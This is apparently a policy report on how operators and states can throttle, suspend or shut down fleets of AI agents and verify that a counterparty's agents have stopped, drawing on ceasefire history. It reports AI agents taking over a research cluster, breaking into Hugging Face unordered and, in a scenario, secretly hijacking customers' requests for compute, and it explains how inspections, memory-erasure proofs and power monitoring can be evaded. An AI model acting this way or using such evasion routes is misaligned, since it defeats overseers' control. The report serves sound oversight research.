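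### Graduated responses

According to O'Brien and colleagues, a developer can block particular users, limit how often people use a model, remove some of its abilities, forbid certain uses, or shut it down, and it can combine these measures. The AI Kill Switch Act likewise allows throttling and suspension as well as shutdown. If we add a return to an earlier version, the main steps for the purchasing fleet would be as follows.

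| Step | What the purchasing agents could still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Place one order an hour each, most urgent first | A single order can still be disastrous |
| Restrict a capability | Ask for quotes, but not buy | Staff have to place the urgent orders |
| Suspend | Nothing, but they keep their place | Half-finished purchases are left waiting |
| Return to an earlier version | Everything the older version could do | The older version may share the fault or have its own |
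| Shut down | Nothing | Everyone who depends on the agents needs a fallback |

The order of the rows is approximate. Going back to an earlier version can be more dangerous than suspending the system, as Knight discovered. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw older versions too if it can't tell whether they are safe.

A developer can also restrict some customers less than others. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, people use agents based on a company's model to undermine a small country's government and steal secrets about computer chips. The company limits how many requests each customer can make per hour, but exempts emergency services and energy companies that it has approved in advance. In another scenario, the company decides against such exemptions because attackers could break into the approved customers' accounts and use them to continue.

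Restricting only some of an agent's capabilities can preserve the ones people need to understand an emergency. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes automatic pauses for military AI, modelled on the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices move too fast. Attacks would pause or slow down, but surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening. The paper acknowledges that a pause could favour an aggressor who avoids triggering it.

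### The cost of false alarms

Most alarms about a large fleet may be false. If a monitor checks each of the 4,000 purchasing agents once a day and wrongly flags one healthy agent in a thousand, it raises four false alarms a day. Pausing one flagged agent causes little disruption, but stopping the whole fleet each time would leave the shops without a purchasing system, and the staff would soon learn to ignore the monitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filtering a model's output, and a high one for a shutdown.

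Suppose staff need an hour to find out whether an alarm about the whole fleet is genuine. In that hour, a real fault would cost $1 million if the agents worked at full speed and $100,000 if they worked at a tenth of it. Whether or not the fault is real, throttling them to that speed costs only $30,000 in lost business, because urgent orders still go through, while suspending them costs $100,000.

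| Response during the hour | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost if the alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Throttle to a tenth | $30,000 | $130,000 |
| Suspend | $100,000 | $100,000 |

On these figures, throttling has the lowest expected cost if the chance that the alarm is genuine is between about 3 and 70 per cent. The company does better to let the agents work while it investigates if the chance is lower than that, and to suspend them if it is higher.

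### Do gradual steps give a dangerous system time?

However, a dangerous agent could copy data, create accounts or start sub-agents while staff try one mild measure after another. In July, OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster before responders began to stop them.

The same arithmetic supports the objection when more is at stake. If the fault could do ten times as much damage ($10 million in an hour at full speed, $1 million when throttled), suspending the fleet becomes the cheapest choice once the chance that the alarm is genuine passes 7 per cent, instead of 70. The case for throttling also depends on slower agents doing proportionally less harm. That is reasonable for surplus oranges, but a throttled agent can still give away a password in one message.

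O'Brien and colleagues accept that automated systems can fail too fast for people to keep up, and cite Knight as an example. For such cases, they propose letting some measures trigger automatically, as a reactor's protection system does. Their scheme doesn't require a company to try the mild steps first, so the company can go straight to a shutdown if the danger is severe.

One of their own scenarios shows the risk of suspending only some access. A model begins secretly taking over other customers' requests to get more computing power. When more than 3 per cent of responses are unsatisfactory, an automatic limit suspends access for everyone except a few essential customers. The model keeps taking over their requests, which helps the security team work out what is happening, but the team doesn't finish its analysis until 5 a.m., at least three hours after the trouble began. The head of the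 team then orders a full shutdown without waking the chief executive, as the company's written plan allows. By then, the model has had several more hours to use whatever access remained.

Throttling the purchasing fleet would probably be a sensible first response to a strange price. If an agent were found creating administrator accounts, the case for suspending the fleet immediately would be much stronger, even though doing so would leave some oranges in the wrong warehouse.

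## How have armed forces been told to stop, and how was it checked?

A government can't throttle or suspend another country's AI agents, so it has to get that country to order them to stop and then find out whether they all did. Armies and navies have faced this problem for centuries, and some of their solutions don't depend on every unit hearing the order in time.

### Deadlines that depended on distance

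American and British negotiators signed the Treaty of Ghent on 24 December 1814 to end the War of 1812. News could cross the Atlantic only by ship, and American forces won the Battle of New Orleans on 8 January 1815, before either army had heard about the treaty. The treaty ended hostilities only once both sides had ratified it, which happened in February, so neither army had broken the agreement. The National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)*, which reproduces the treaty, nevertheless places the battle "after the official peace".

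The treaty required both governments, immediately after ratification, to send orders to stop fighting. Ships at sea would get those orders late, so the treaty set a deadline for each part of the ocean. If either navy captured a vessel after the deadline, it had to return it.

| Where the capture took place | Days allowed after ratification |
|---|---|
| Off the North American coast, between 23 and 50 degrees north | 12 |
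| The rest of the North Atlantic, the British and Irish Channels, the Gulf of Mexico and the West Indies | 30 |
| The North Seas, the Baltic and the Mediterranean | 40 |
| The Atlantic from the equator to the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 |
| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 |
| The rest of the world | 120 |

The two sides were to exchange ratifications in Washington, so American waters had the shortest deadline and even the English Channel had 30 days.

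If a captain seized a merchant ship in the South Atlantic on day 50, his country could keep it, but by day 70 it had to return any ship he seized, whether or not he had heard about the peace. The two governments needed to establish only where and when the capture took place. They did not have to argue about whether the captain had heard, which they could hardly have settled because only he and his crew knew what news had reached them. The remedy was limited, since returning a ship could not bring back sailors who had died defending it.

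The head of purchasing could make a similar arrangement with her suppliers. They might agree that any order an agent places more than an hour after she announces a stop is void, even if the agent never received her message. She would set that limit according to how long an agent might be offline, since distance hardly matters when a network can carry a message around the world in under a second.

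### German submarines in May 1945

By 1945 a navy could reach its ships by radio within minutes, but some ships still missed the message. German forces in the Netherlands, Denmark and north-west Germany surrendered to the British on 4 May. *The German Surrender Documents* covered naval ships in those areas and set the end of hostilities for 8 a.m. British time on 5 May. Admiral Karl Dönitz, Hitler's successor, ordered Germany's submarines to stop fighting from the same day.

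On 5 May the submarine U-853 sank the coal ship *Black Point* off Rhode Island, killing 12 of its 46 crew. Another submarine, U-881, probably never received the order to stop, according to *H-Gram 047* from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command. American forces sank it at about 5 a.m. on 6 May, killing everyone aboard. According to a post on a merchant navy forum, *The end of the u-boat war at sea*, U-2336 sank two ships on 7 May and its commander said he had never received the order. The post is weak evidence, and the commander had good reason to say this even if it was false.

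Hiroo Onoda, the Japanese soldier on Lubang, received a genuine order but thought it was fake, whereas the crew of U-881 had probably heard nothing. The crew of an enemy ship would have seen only that the submarine was still on patrol, and would have had to decide whether to attack it without knowing whether its crew had missed the order or disbelieved it.

Dönitz also had trouble taking back an order. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe* recounts that on 5 May his staff apparently sent the codeword "Regenbogen" ("Rainbow"), which told crews to sink their own submarines. He seems to have cancelled it within eight minutes, but crews sank 87 boats that day. Some crews may have missed the cancellation, and others may have preferred sinking their boats to handing them over. Of the remaining submarines, 98 surrendered in port, 52 surrendered at sea, and four reached neutral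 ports in Portugal and South America.

By these figures, about 97 per cent of the submarines still afloat surrendered to the Allies. But the 87 that their crews sank make up more than a third of the total. Those crews had kept the ceasefire, since the sunken submarines could no longer attack anyone, but the Allies could not inspect or use them. An operator could face the same problem if its agents responded to a stop order by deleting their records. The agents would have stopped, but investigators would have less evidence of what they had done.

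### Mines that stop by themselves

An ordinary land mine cannot receive a radio signal to stop when a war ends. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, therefore requires many anti-personnel mines (those set off by people rather than vehicles) to stop working without an order.

The protocol requires two mechanisms in every anti-personnel mine that an army scatters from aircraft or fires from a distance. The first must destroy at least 90 per cent of activated mines within 30 days. The second is a backup that disables the mine when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

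Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines. Up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 remain, the backup would have to disable at least 990 of them. A person clearing the field would still have to treat all 1,000 as dangerous, because a mine with a flat battery can look exactly like a live one.

These limits set in advance how much non-compliance is allowed, but an army must still deal with the mines that are left. The protocol requires the parties to clear or secure their minefields without delay after active hostilities end. They must also keep records of scattered mines, including their number and type, the estimated area, and how long they take to destroy themselves. A search team can use these records to work out how many mines might remain and when most of them should be gone.

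The percentages are standards for how manufacturers design and build the mines, so a particular field could still contain more than 10 live ones. The protocol also exempts hand-laid mines from the limits if they are in a marked area that troops monitor and a fence or similar barrier protects. For mines they already had, countries could postpone compliance with parts of these rules for up to nine years after the protocol took effect.

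If the purchasing fleet's 4,000 agents met the same standard, up to 400 could still be running after 30 days and up to four after 120 days. That is much too slow for a company with a faulty price feed. Unlike a surviving mine, which stays where it is, a surviving agent might also start new agents. Still, an operator that builds expiry times into its agents could state how many failures its design allows and test a sample of agents against that figure.

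### How a modern ceasefire works

Soldiers told to stop fighting may not know whether they can still repair a trench, fly a surveillance drone or bring up food. According to the United Nations Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), a good agreement specifies when and where the ceasefire applies and which activities it permits and prohibits. In Liberia in 1993, for example, the parties prohibited attacks, arms imports and changes to military positions. Technical terms have no universal definitions, so the parties should also write a shared glossary.

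If the purchasing company and its freight company agreed to stop their agents together, they would need to define stopping just as precisely. Otherwise, one might consider booking a lorry for oranges already paid for a violation, while the other considered it permitted cleanup.

The next step is often to separate the forces, so that a nervous soldier or a stray shot is less likely to restart the fighting. In Western Sahara, a military agreement created a strip 5 kilometres wide that armed forces may not enter. They also may not fire weapons or move troops in a restricted area next to it, which is 30 kilometres wide. Zones like these also make violations easier to recognise, because a tank in the strip is a violation whatever its crew intends to do.

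To plan a withdrawal, each side may have to disclose where its forces are and what weapons they have. Both sides are generally reluctant to do so, because the other could use the information to attack if the ceasefire failed. The UN guidance suggests that mediators may find it easier to begin with the criteria for moving forces and discuss positions later.

The two sides also need a way to talk. Before moving troops, a commander can use a hotline to tell the other side, which might otherwise mistake the movement for an attack.

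Observers then watch what happens. The guidance distinguishes between monitoring, verification and investigation. After an explosion, for example, a monitor reports hearing it. A verification team visits the site and confirms that a shell landed where the agreement prohibits firing. Investigators examine the crater and try to work out who fired. They usually submit their findings to an oversight body, which decides who was responsible.

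In the UN's model, local teams report to regional committees, which report to a main committee. Local teams try to settle disputes first and refer them upwards only if they fail. The committees often include officers from both sides, who get to know each other and can sort out a misunderstanding before anyone retaliates. Some also include outsiders. Myanmar's 2015 ceasefire set up a committee of the army, ethnic armed groups and civil society, with no international members.

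PeaceRep's *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) argues that monitoring is better at building confidence and keeping the parties in contact than at policing violations. It also needs the parties' support, and may make matters worse without it. PeaceRep points out the paradox that monitoring is often most needed where it is least workable.

### The OSCE mission in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent monitors to Ukraine in March 2014, shortly before fighting broke out in the east. *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022) describes its Special Monitoring Mission as the world's largest dedicated ceasefire monitoring operation run by a third party. People once held it up as a model. It monitored a ceasefire until Russia's full-scale invasion in early 2022, which it could not prevent.

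The mission used cameras and drones partly to keep its staff out of danger, according to ZIF, a German centre for peace operations. The equipment could also reach places that people could not, and watch at night, when many violations happen. But *Enabling Peace* (Kemp, 2026), a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that the fighters began to shoot at the cameras and drones and to interfere with the drones' operation. Parties to a conflict often think they will face milder consequences for attacking a machine than for obstructing a human monitor. They may also attack the equipment to find out how much the monitors can see and how they will react.

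If a monitoring camera records 20 explosions a night and someone destroys it, the count falls to zero even if the shelling continues. A count of violations is therefore useful only alongside a record of where and when the monitors could watch. The count also depends on what the parties agree to include. Kemp considers it unworkable to report every burst of small-arms fire.

The mission's greater weakness was that it could not establish who was responsible for violations. Verjee lists this among the mission's main limitations, along with disagreements over what its mandate meant. According to Kemp, when monitors publish violations without naming a culprit, each side can pick out the incidents that suit it and blame the other, or use the reports to question the monitors' objectivity. Verjee and Valerie Sticher, a researcher at ETH Zurich, have since argued that future missions need a clear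 strategy, the ability to attribute violations and a balanced use of technology, Swissinfo reported.

Kemp warns that without a way to hold violators to account, monitoring technology provides "real-time reporting of bad behaviour, with no consequences". He recommends a joint military commission to follow up violations, and would count attacks on the monitoring equipment as violations too.

### Plans for a larger ceasefire

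Kemp discusses how to monitor a possible new ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. The front line is more than 1,000 kilometres long, so with a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide, monitors would have to cover some 15,000 square kilometres, parts of it heavily mined. Kemp suggests combining human patrols with satellites, drones, radar and cameras, so that one method can cover gaps in another. Sensors that detect vibrations in the ground and air could provide basic coverage of explosions across the whole zone.

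If both armies and the monitors own similar drones, an observer can't tell by sight which ones are allowed in the buffer zone. Kemp describes a proposal for every authorised drone to transmit a rapidly changing digital signature that both sides can check against a shared register. A drone without a valid signature would set off an alarm. People could then respond to an intruder before identifying its owner, although someone would still have to find out who sent it.

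Another proposal is to place sensors on an army's own side of the line. The army might accept them because they are most likely to detect violations by the enemy opposite. Kemp thinks a side that rejects advanced technology as too intrusive should accept more human monitors instead. The OSCE learned that people easily mistake monitoring for spying, so the parties would have to agree in detail on what equipment the monitors may use and who sees the results.

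### The missing map in Gaza

The Gaza ceasefire agreement of October 2025 omitted some of these details. The Global Observatory's *Achieving a Genuine Ceasefire in Gaza* (2025) contrasts it with the African Union's negotiations over Darfur in 2005 and 2006, in which the essay's author took part. Mediators in those talks considered it essential to map where each side's forces were and where they would move once the ceasefire began. According to the essay, the Gaza plan ignored this basic step.

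Without an agreed map, an observer who sees soldiers at a crossroads can't tell whether they have just advanced or were already there when the ceasefire started. Similarly, an operator without a list of its agents can't tell whether an agent it finds is new or one that failed to stop.

The essay also argues that the parties to a strong ceasefire expect violations, both accidental and deliberate. They therefore need a joint body to monitor the forces, verify reports and settle disputes. If they expect perfect compliance, they may take the first stray shot as proof that the other side never meant to stop.

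### Can a ceasefire cover cyberattacks?

Hackers cannot withdraw behind a line as soldiers can. Sean Kane and Govinda Clayton examined this problem in *Cyber Ceasefires*, a 2021 study for the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich. According to Kemp, they warned that leaving cyberattacks out of an agreement creates confusion about what it prohibits, which either side could exploit. At a minimum, negotiators could raise the issue, define a cyberattack and agree on some basic restraints.

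Their work contributed to UN DPPA's *Addressing the Malicious Use of Information and Communications Technologies in Mediation Processes* (2024), a practice note for mediators. The note distinguishes cyber operations, in which someone breaks into an opponent's systems, from internet shutdowns, in which a government cuts off a region through networks it controls. As of December 2024, no agreement had been dedicated to either one in an armed conflict, though some broader agreements had touched on them.

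Internet shutdowns are easier to monitor, because it is usually clear who is responsible and organisations such as NetBlocks can see from public data whether traffic has returned. In November 2022, Ethiopia's government agreed to restore essential services in the Tigray region as part of a deal to end the fighting. The following January, the state telephone company announced that it had reconnected 27 towns and cities. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding charity, notes that a local shutdown in Myanmar's Rakhine state also ended after a ceasefire.

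Monitoring cyber operations is much harder. An investigator has to find out where an attack came from, who carried it out and how independent they were of the government. If a group of volunteers attacks a power company during a ceasefire, the government may have ordered it, tolerated it or known nothing about it. With AI agents, it is also possible that nobody ordered the attack, as with July's break-in at Hugging Face.

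Preparations for an attack can also be invisible. A monitor might notice tanks assembling near the border, but not malicious software that an army planted in a railway's computers months earlier. A quiet week would not prove that the army had removed it. UN DPPA suggests that a peace agreement could commit the parties to remove such software, but the intelligence agencies that planted it may be unwilling to admit it exists. A monitor who searched for it would probably also see secrets unrelated to the ceasefire.

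Kemp concludes that a cyber ceasefire would be very easy to break and very difficult to monitor. He advises negotiators to keep detailed limits on cyberattacks out of the main ceasefire, so that an attack by a rogue group doesn't end the whole agreement. The limits could go in a separate, linked agreement, though leaders may treat it as less important.

Negotiators have often left cyberattacks out of ceasefire talks. After the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Tech Policy Press' *For true peace ceasefires must address digital warfare too* observed that no party's demands for a ceasefire or peace mentioned cyberattacks, although hackers had been active during the fighting. In July 2026, experts consulted by the Paris Peace Forum and Access Now (2026) mostly agreed that a "digital ceasefire" should protect people's internet access as well as stop attacks, but the meeting's summary also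 describes obstacles to putting one into practice.

When monitors can't establish who is responsible for an incident, the UN practice note recommends the more modest aim of keeping it from escalating. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to set up links for their technical staff, militaries and senior officials to communicate about cyber incidents. Such links could also help if one country's AI agents broke into another's systems during a stand-down. The country responsible could call to say that it had not ordered the attack and was trying to stop it. But it would first have to notice what its agents were doing, and the other country would still have to decide whether to believe it.

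## How could one party verify that another's agents have stopped?

If a rival says over a hotline that it has stopped its AI agents, a country can't easily check, because the agents ran on the rival's machines and the rival keeps the records. A company has the same difficulty with a counterparty, meaning another company or state whose agents it can't command or freely inspect.

Suppose the freight company that carries the shops' oranges tells the head of purchasing that all its booking agents have stopped. To prove this, the company has to account for every machine that could run an agent. Proving that it had an agent would have been easier, since it could have had one book a lorry while she watched. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the same asymmetry for states, which can easily show that they have an AI capability but struggle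 to show that they lack it.

The freight company can use the same chips to run a booking agent or to forecast traffic, so a busy chip is not evidence of a running agent. Proof that the agents have stopped also goes out of date, because someone could restart them the day after an inspection.

### Declared machines and hidden ones

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from what each side declares about its AI chips and how it uses them. A verifier then has to answer three questions:

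- Did the declared machines do the work that the other side says they did, and do the rules allow it?
- Did those machines do any other work?
- Does the other side have machines that it hasn't declared?

Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part, because a state that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to get caught. Excellent checks on the freight company's main data centre would not make up for a poor search for its other machines.

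These proposals concern projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, such as training a new model. A fleet of agents may need far fewer chips, and its operator may be able to restart it in minutes. Methods that would detect a large training project could easily miss such a fleet.

### Two companies or two states

If both companies are in the same country, they share courts and regulators, and perhaps a cloud provider that neither of them controls. The head of purchasing could negotiate a contractual right to audit the freight company, and sue if it refused an audit. Regulators can also check companies' claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

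Two rival states have no shared court that could compel either of them to open a data centre for inspection. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Witnesses are also harder to find, because a government could get its chip designers, cloud providers and AI companies to hide a violation together, a case that Baker and colleagues consider.

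### Methods and how far they have come

| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's records | Requests to the model after the stop | Models running elsewhere | In everyday use |
| Remote attestation | Which software a machine is running | Machines that send no report | On sale, but doubtful against a hostile state |
| Proof of erasure | That a machine no longer holds a model | Copies on other machines | Early experiments |
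| Power sensors | A large amount of unexplained computing | A small fleet on busy machines | Sensors exist, but the analysis is unfinished |
| Network taps | Undeclared data going in or out | Machines with no tap | Proposed designs |
| Inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | What the chips are computing | Long used for nuclear weapons |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Hidden projects of any kind | Projects that very few people know about | In use |

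In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They said only "maybe" to whether the same effort would make it possible to verify an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies, which is closer to a stand-down. In late November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues still found in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification mechanisms varied in maturity and needed more research and testing.

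### The provider's records

If the freight company rents its model, the provider's logs and bills will show whether requests continued after the stop. When both parties are companies, this may be the best evidence available, because the provider has little reason to lie for either of them. But the records show only that an account was active, so a clerk asking the model to translate an email might look much like an agent. They also don't cover agents that run on another provider's model or a downloaded one.

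When the operator is its own provider, its logs are not independent evidence that its agents have stopped. They may be incomplete even if the company is honest, as OpenAI found in July when its staff overlooked a checkpoint that was still in use.

### Signed reports from the hardware

Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check what software a machine is running. It usually works like this:

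1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip.
2. When the machine starts, it calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The verifier sends the machine a new random number.
4. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint, and the verifier compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

The random number keeps an old report from passing as a current one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that the same family of chip features can keep the work itself private, so the freight company could prove which program a machine was running without showing its customers' data. The UK AI Security Institute has already used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

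A report that a machine is running approved traffic software at noon doesn't show what the machine ran at eleven. Baker and colleagues outline a stronger form of reporting, in which chips would sign a certificate for every job and the owner couldn't delete certificates or stop the chip from making them. Developers have built a limited version that signs certificates, but the complete record is still a proposal.

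The main doubt is whether the chips are secure enough. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind, according to Intel. A company might accept that risk with a business partner, but a state would have to assume that a rival could exploit such flaws on machines in the rival's own buildings. Engineers often can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million AI chips at about $120 billion. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that current AI chips give outsiders few measurements they can trust.

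### Proof that a machine has erased its memory

A machine that has stopped running an agent may still hold the model and the agent's unfinished work. The machine's owner can delete them, but an outsider needs evidence that they are gone. One way to get it is to make the machine fill its memory with data the outsider has chosen, which leaves no room for anything else.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a blog post for Amodo Design, describes experiments with this idea. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the machine uses it to calculate a very long series of numbers and store them throughout its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random positions and allows only a moment for each answer. A machine that had kept a model in part of its memory would not have stored all the numbers.

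Such a machine might try to recalculate a missing number when the verifier asked for it, so the time limit has to be too short. In the experiments, the processor could do 40.9 million calculation steps a second. With a limit of one millisecond, it could do:

40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900 steps

The verifier asks only for numbers that take at least 65,536 steps to recalculate, so the machine can't answer in time unless it has stored them.

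The experimenters tried the basic method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. From further tests on data-centre hardware, they estimate that erasing the working memory of one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Erasing the disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply during long writes. They expect that the machine would need no more than about one gigabyte left unerased to keep working.

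A machine could also pass by copying the model somewhere else first. According to the post, everything in the system must therefore be erased at once, including the memory in network switches. Even then, the proof covers only the machines that took part. Erasing the agents' records would also make it harder to restart them after a stand-down or to find out what they had done.

### Power and network monitoring

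AI chips use a lot of electricity, so a verifier could compare a data centre's power use with the work its owner has declared. Baker and colleagues list three warning signs: the chips draw more power than the declared work needs, the work takes longer than it should, or the pattern of power use looks wrong.

How well power monitoring works depends on whether the rest of the data centre keeps running. Suppose the freight company uses 1,000 racks of servers that each draw 100 kilowatts, for a total of 100 megawatts. If it promises to turn them all off but leaves ten running agents, those ten will draw 1 megawatt, which is easy to notice. If it promises to stop only the agents and keep the other 990 racks working, the verifier has to predict how much power those 990 need. An error of 3 per cent could leave about 3 megawatts unexplained, three times as much as the ten racks use.

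A complete shutdown is therefore much easier to verify than a selective one, but it also stops all the honest work. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could go undetected within such sensors' margins of error.

Network taps monitor data instead of electricity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every wire that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap calculates hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data, and the auditor stores them. The auditor can later pick some hashes and require the data centre's owner to send the matching data to a closed facility, which checks it without revealing secrets.

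This suits agents quite well, because a booking agent can't hire a lorry without sending a message to someone. The device does not exist yet, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. An earlier version of the paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), leaves undeclared computers "fully outside" its scope, so an agent on an office computer with its own internet connection would go unnoticed.

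### Inspecting data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries register their AI chips and let inspectors check a random sample of them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that work compares such visits to inspections under the START treaties on nuclear weapons. Inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras without new technology, but they would need permission to enter.

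Inspectors may not have time to open everything. Suppose ten of the freight company's 1,000 racks still run agents, and inspectors open 100 racks at random. The chance that they leave a particular one of the ten closed is 900 in 1,000. If they do, 899 of the other 999 racks also stay closed, so the chance that they miss another of the ten is 899 in 999. Continuing in this way for all ten gives:

900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

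The inspectors have about a 35 per cent chance of missing all ten racks. To get that below 5 per cent, they would have to open about 260.

| Racks still running agents | Chance of missing them all with 100 opened | With 260 opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% |
| 10 | 35% | 5% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |

A modest sample will probably catch a large violation but miss a small one. Inspectors can improve their chances by returning. If they open a new random sample of 100 racks on each of three visits, and the same ten racks are running every time, the chance of missing all ten on every visit falls to about 4 per cent.

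These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise an agent when they open the right rack, and if the agents stay where they are. Software can move between racks much faster than people can walk between them. If the freight company knows which racks the inspectors will open next and has time to move the agents, the inspectors could eventually open all 1,000 and find nothing. A random sample gives the protection in the table only if the choice of racks stays secret until the inspection, or if nothing can move during the inspection.

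*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests continuous monitoring, with cameras and controls around the building, for chips that someone might physically move between visits. Cameras would not show a program moving from one rack to another, so verification would also require a method that monitors the computing itself.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

The other party's employees may know that its agents are still running. Baker and colleagues suggest giving employees regular private contact with verifiers, allowing anonymous reports and offering rewards. Verifiers could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other party's cooperation, and they have often alerted the International Atomic Energy Agency to nuclear violations.

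Relying on insiders to report violations works best when a project involves many people. Published credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 95 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent if only three people knew.

Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods would reliably detect small deployments, because a few people can run a small fleet. Even large projects may have fewer human witnesses as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring the AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but a person could remove that behaviour.

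*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates inspections, whistleblowing and espionage as highly ready, meaning no technological obstacle prevents their use. It gives its lowest rating to monitoring built into chips and to controls on consumer computers. A high rating doesn't mean a government would let inspectors in or protect a whistleblower.

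### Looking for hidden data centres

Equipment in a declared data centre can't detect a fleet running elsewhere. Satellites can spot a large building with a lot of cooling, but Harack and colleagues point out that they reveal a data centre's approximate size, not what it computes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that searching for secret data centres can't be the main part of a verification system, because they are too easy to hide. Such a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered.

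The alternative is to track chips from the factory onward. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, but millions of these chips are already in use and nobody has kept a central record of them. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that checks on exported chips, which governments already want for other reasons, could be a trial for later agreements.

Chip records also limit how much a country could hide. If it has a million AI chips and can account for 980,000, any hidden agents have at most 20,000 to run on, provided that nobody is making chips in secret. This limit is much less reassuring for agents than it would be in an agreement about training the largest models, because 20,000 chips could run a great many agents.

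### Is it worth checking if small fleets can hide?

Some agents don't need AI data centres, because a small enough model with open weights can run on an ordinary computer. Barnett and colleagues warn that preventing the use of a dangerous model becomes very hard once its weights are public. A stored copy is even harder to find than a running one, because a disk in a drawer uses no power and sends no messages. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions how an off switch would work if consumer hardware were enough for dangerous AI, and how quickly a state could build secret data centres.

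Inspection can also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. Harack and colleagues give a similar reason why the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system: effective checks could have exposed biotechnology companies' trade secrets. An AI data centre may hold valuable model weights, customers' data and perhaps military plans.

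The usual reply is that verification doesn't have to find everything. After reviewing almost 40 years of arms control, a study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded that the only workable standard was to detect "militarily significant violations in time to make an appropriate response". Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies a similar standard to AI. A cheat should be very likely to get caught, or else the violation should be too small to matter. If the other side wants to keep its cheating secret, it will hold back when:

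chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Suppose the freight company would gain $10 million by secretly running agents on ten racks and would pay $50 million if inspectors found them. If inspectors open 100 racks, they have a 65 per cent chance of finding the agents, so the company's expected loss is $32.5 million. Running agents on one rack would gain it only $1 million. The chance of detection would fall to 10 per cent, but the expected loss would still be $5 million. In both cases the company does better to keep its promise.

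The reply is convincing as long as a smaller violation brings a smaller gain. That is roughly true of booking lorries, but agents on a single rack might break into a power company, and a state might value that at far more than $5 million. An inspection a month later would also come too late to prevent harm done within hours, which is how quickly OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster.

The objection about secrets is easier to answer, at least in theory. Cankaya's design keeps confidential data inside the monitored site and discloses only what both sides agreed on beforehand. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre, checked by both states, that could test confidential material without letting it out. Both ideas still depend on guards and physical inspections, and neither would help find an undeclared machine.

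Published methods could therefore give fairly good evidence that a large fleet in known data centres had stopped, especially if its operator switched the machines off completely. They can't guarantee that no copy of an agent is running anywhere. Baker and colleagues also expect violations to get easier to hide as chips improve and models need less computing power. They think verification should focus on the newest and most capable systems, to give people time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

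### Acting on an unclear result

A suspicious result may have an innocent cause. Cankaya notes that a hash could fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed a single digit in a computer's memory. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, but a cheat can blame the equipment if the verifier accepts every excuse. Cankaya recommends first testing how often the system raises false alarms, and agreeing in advance how to investigate suspicious results.

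Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating further, then demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of the machines involved, and finally imposing partial penalties. The verifier might also have to find out whether a government ordered a violation or a company acted alone.

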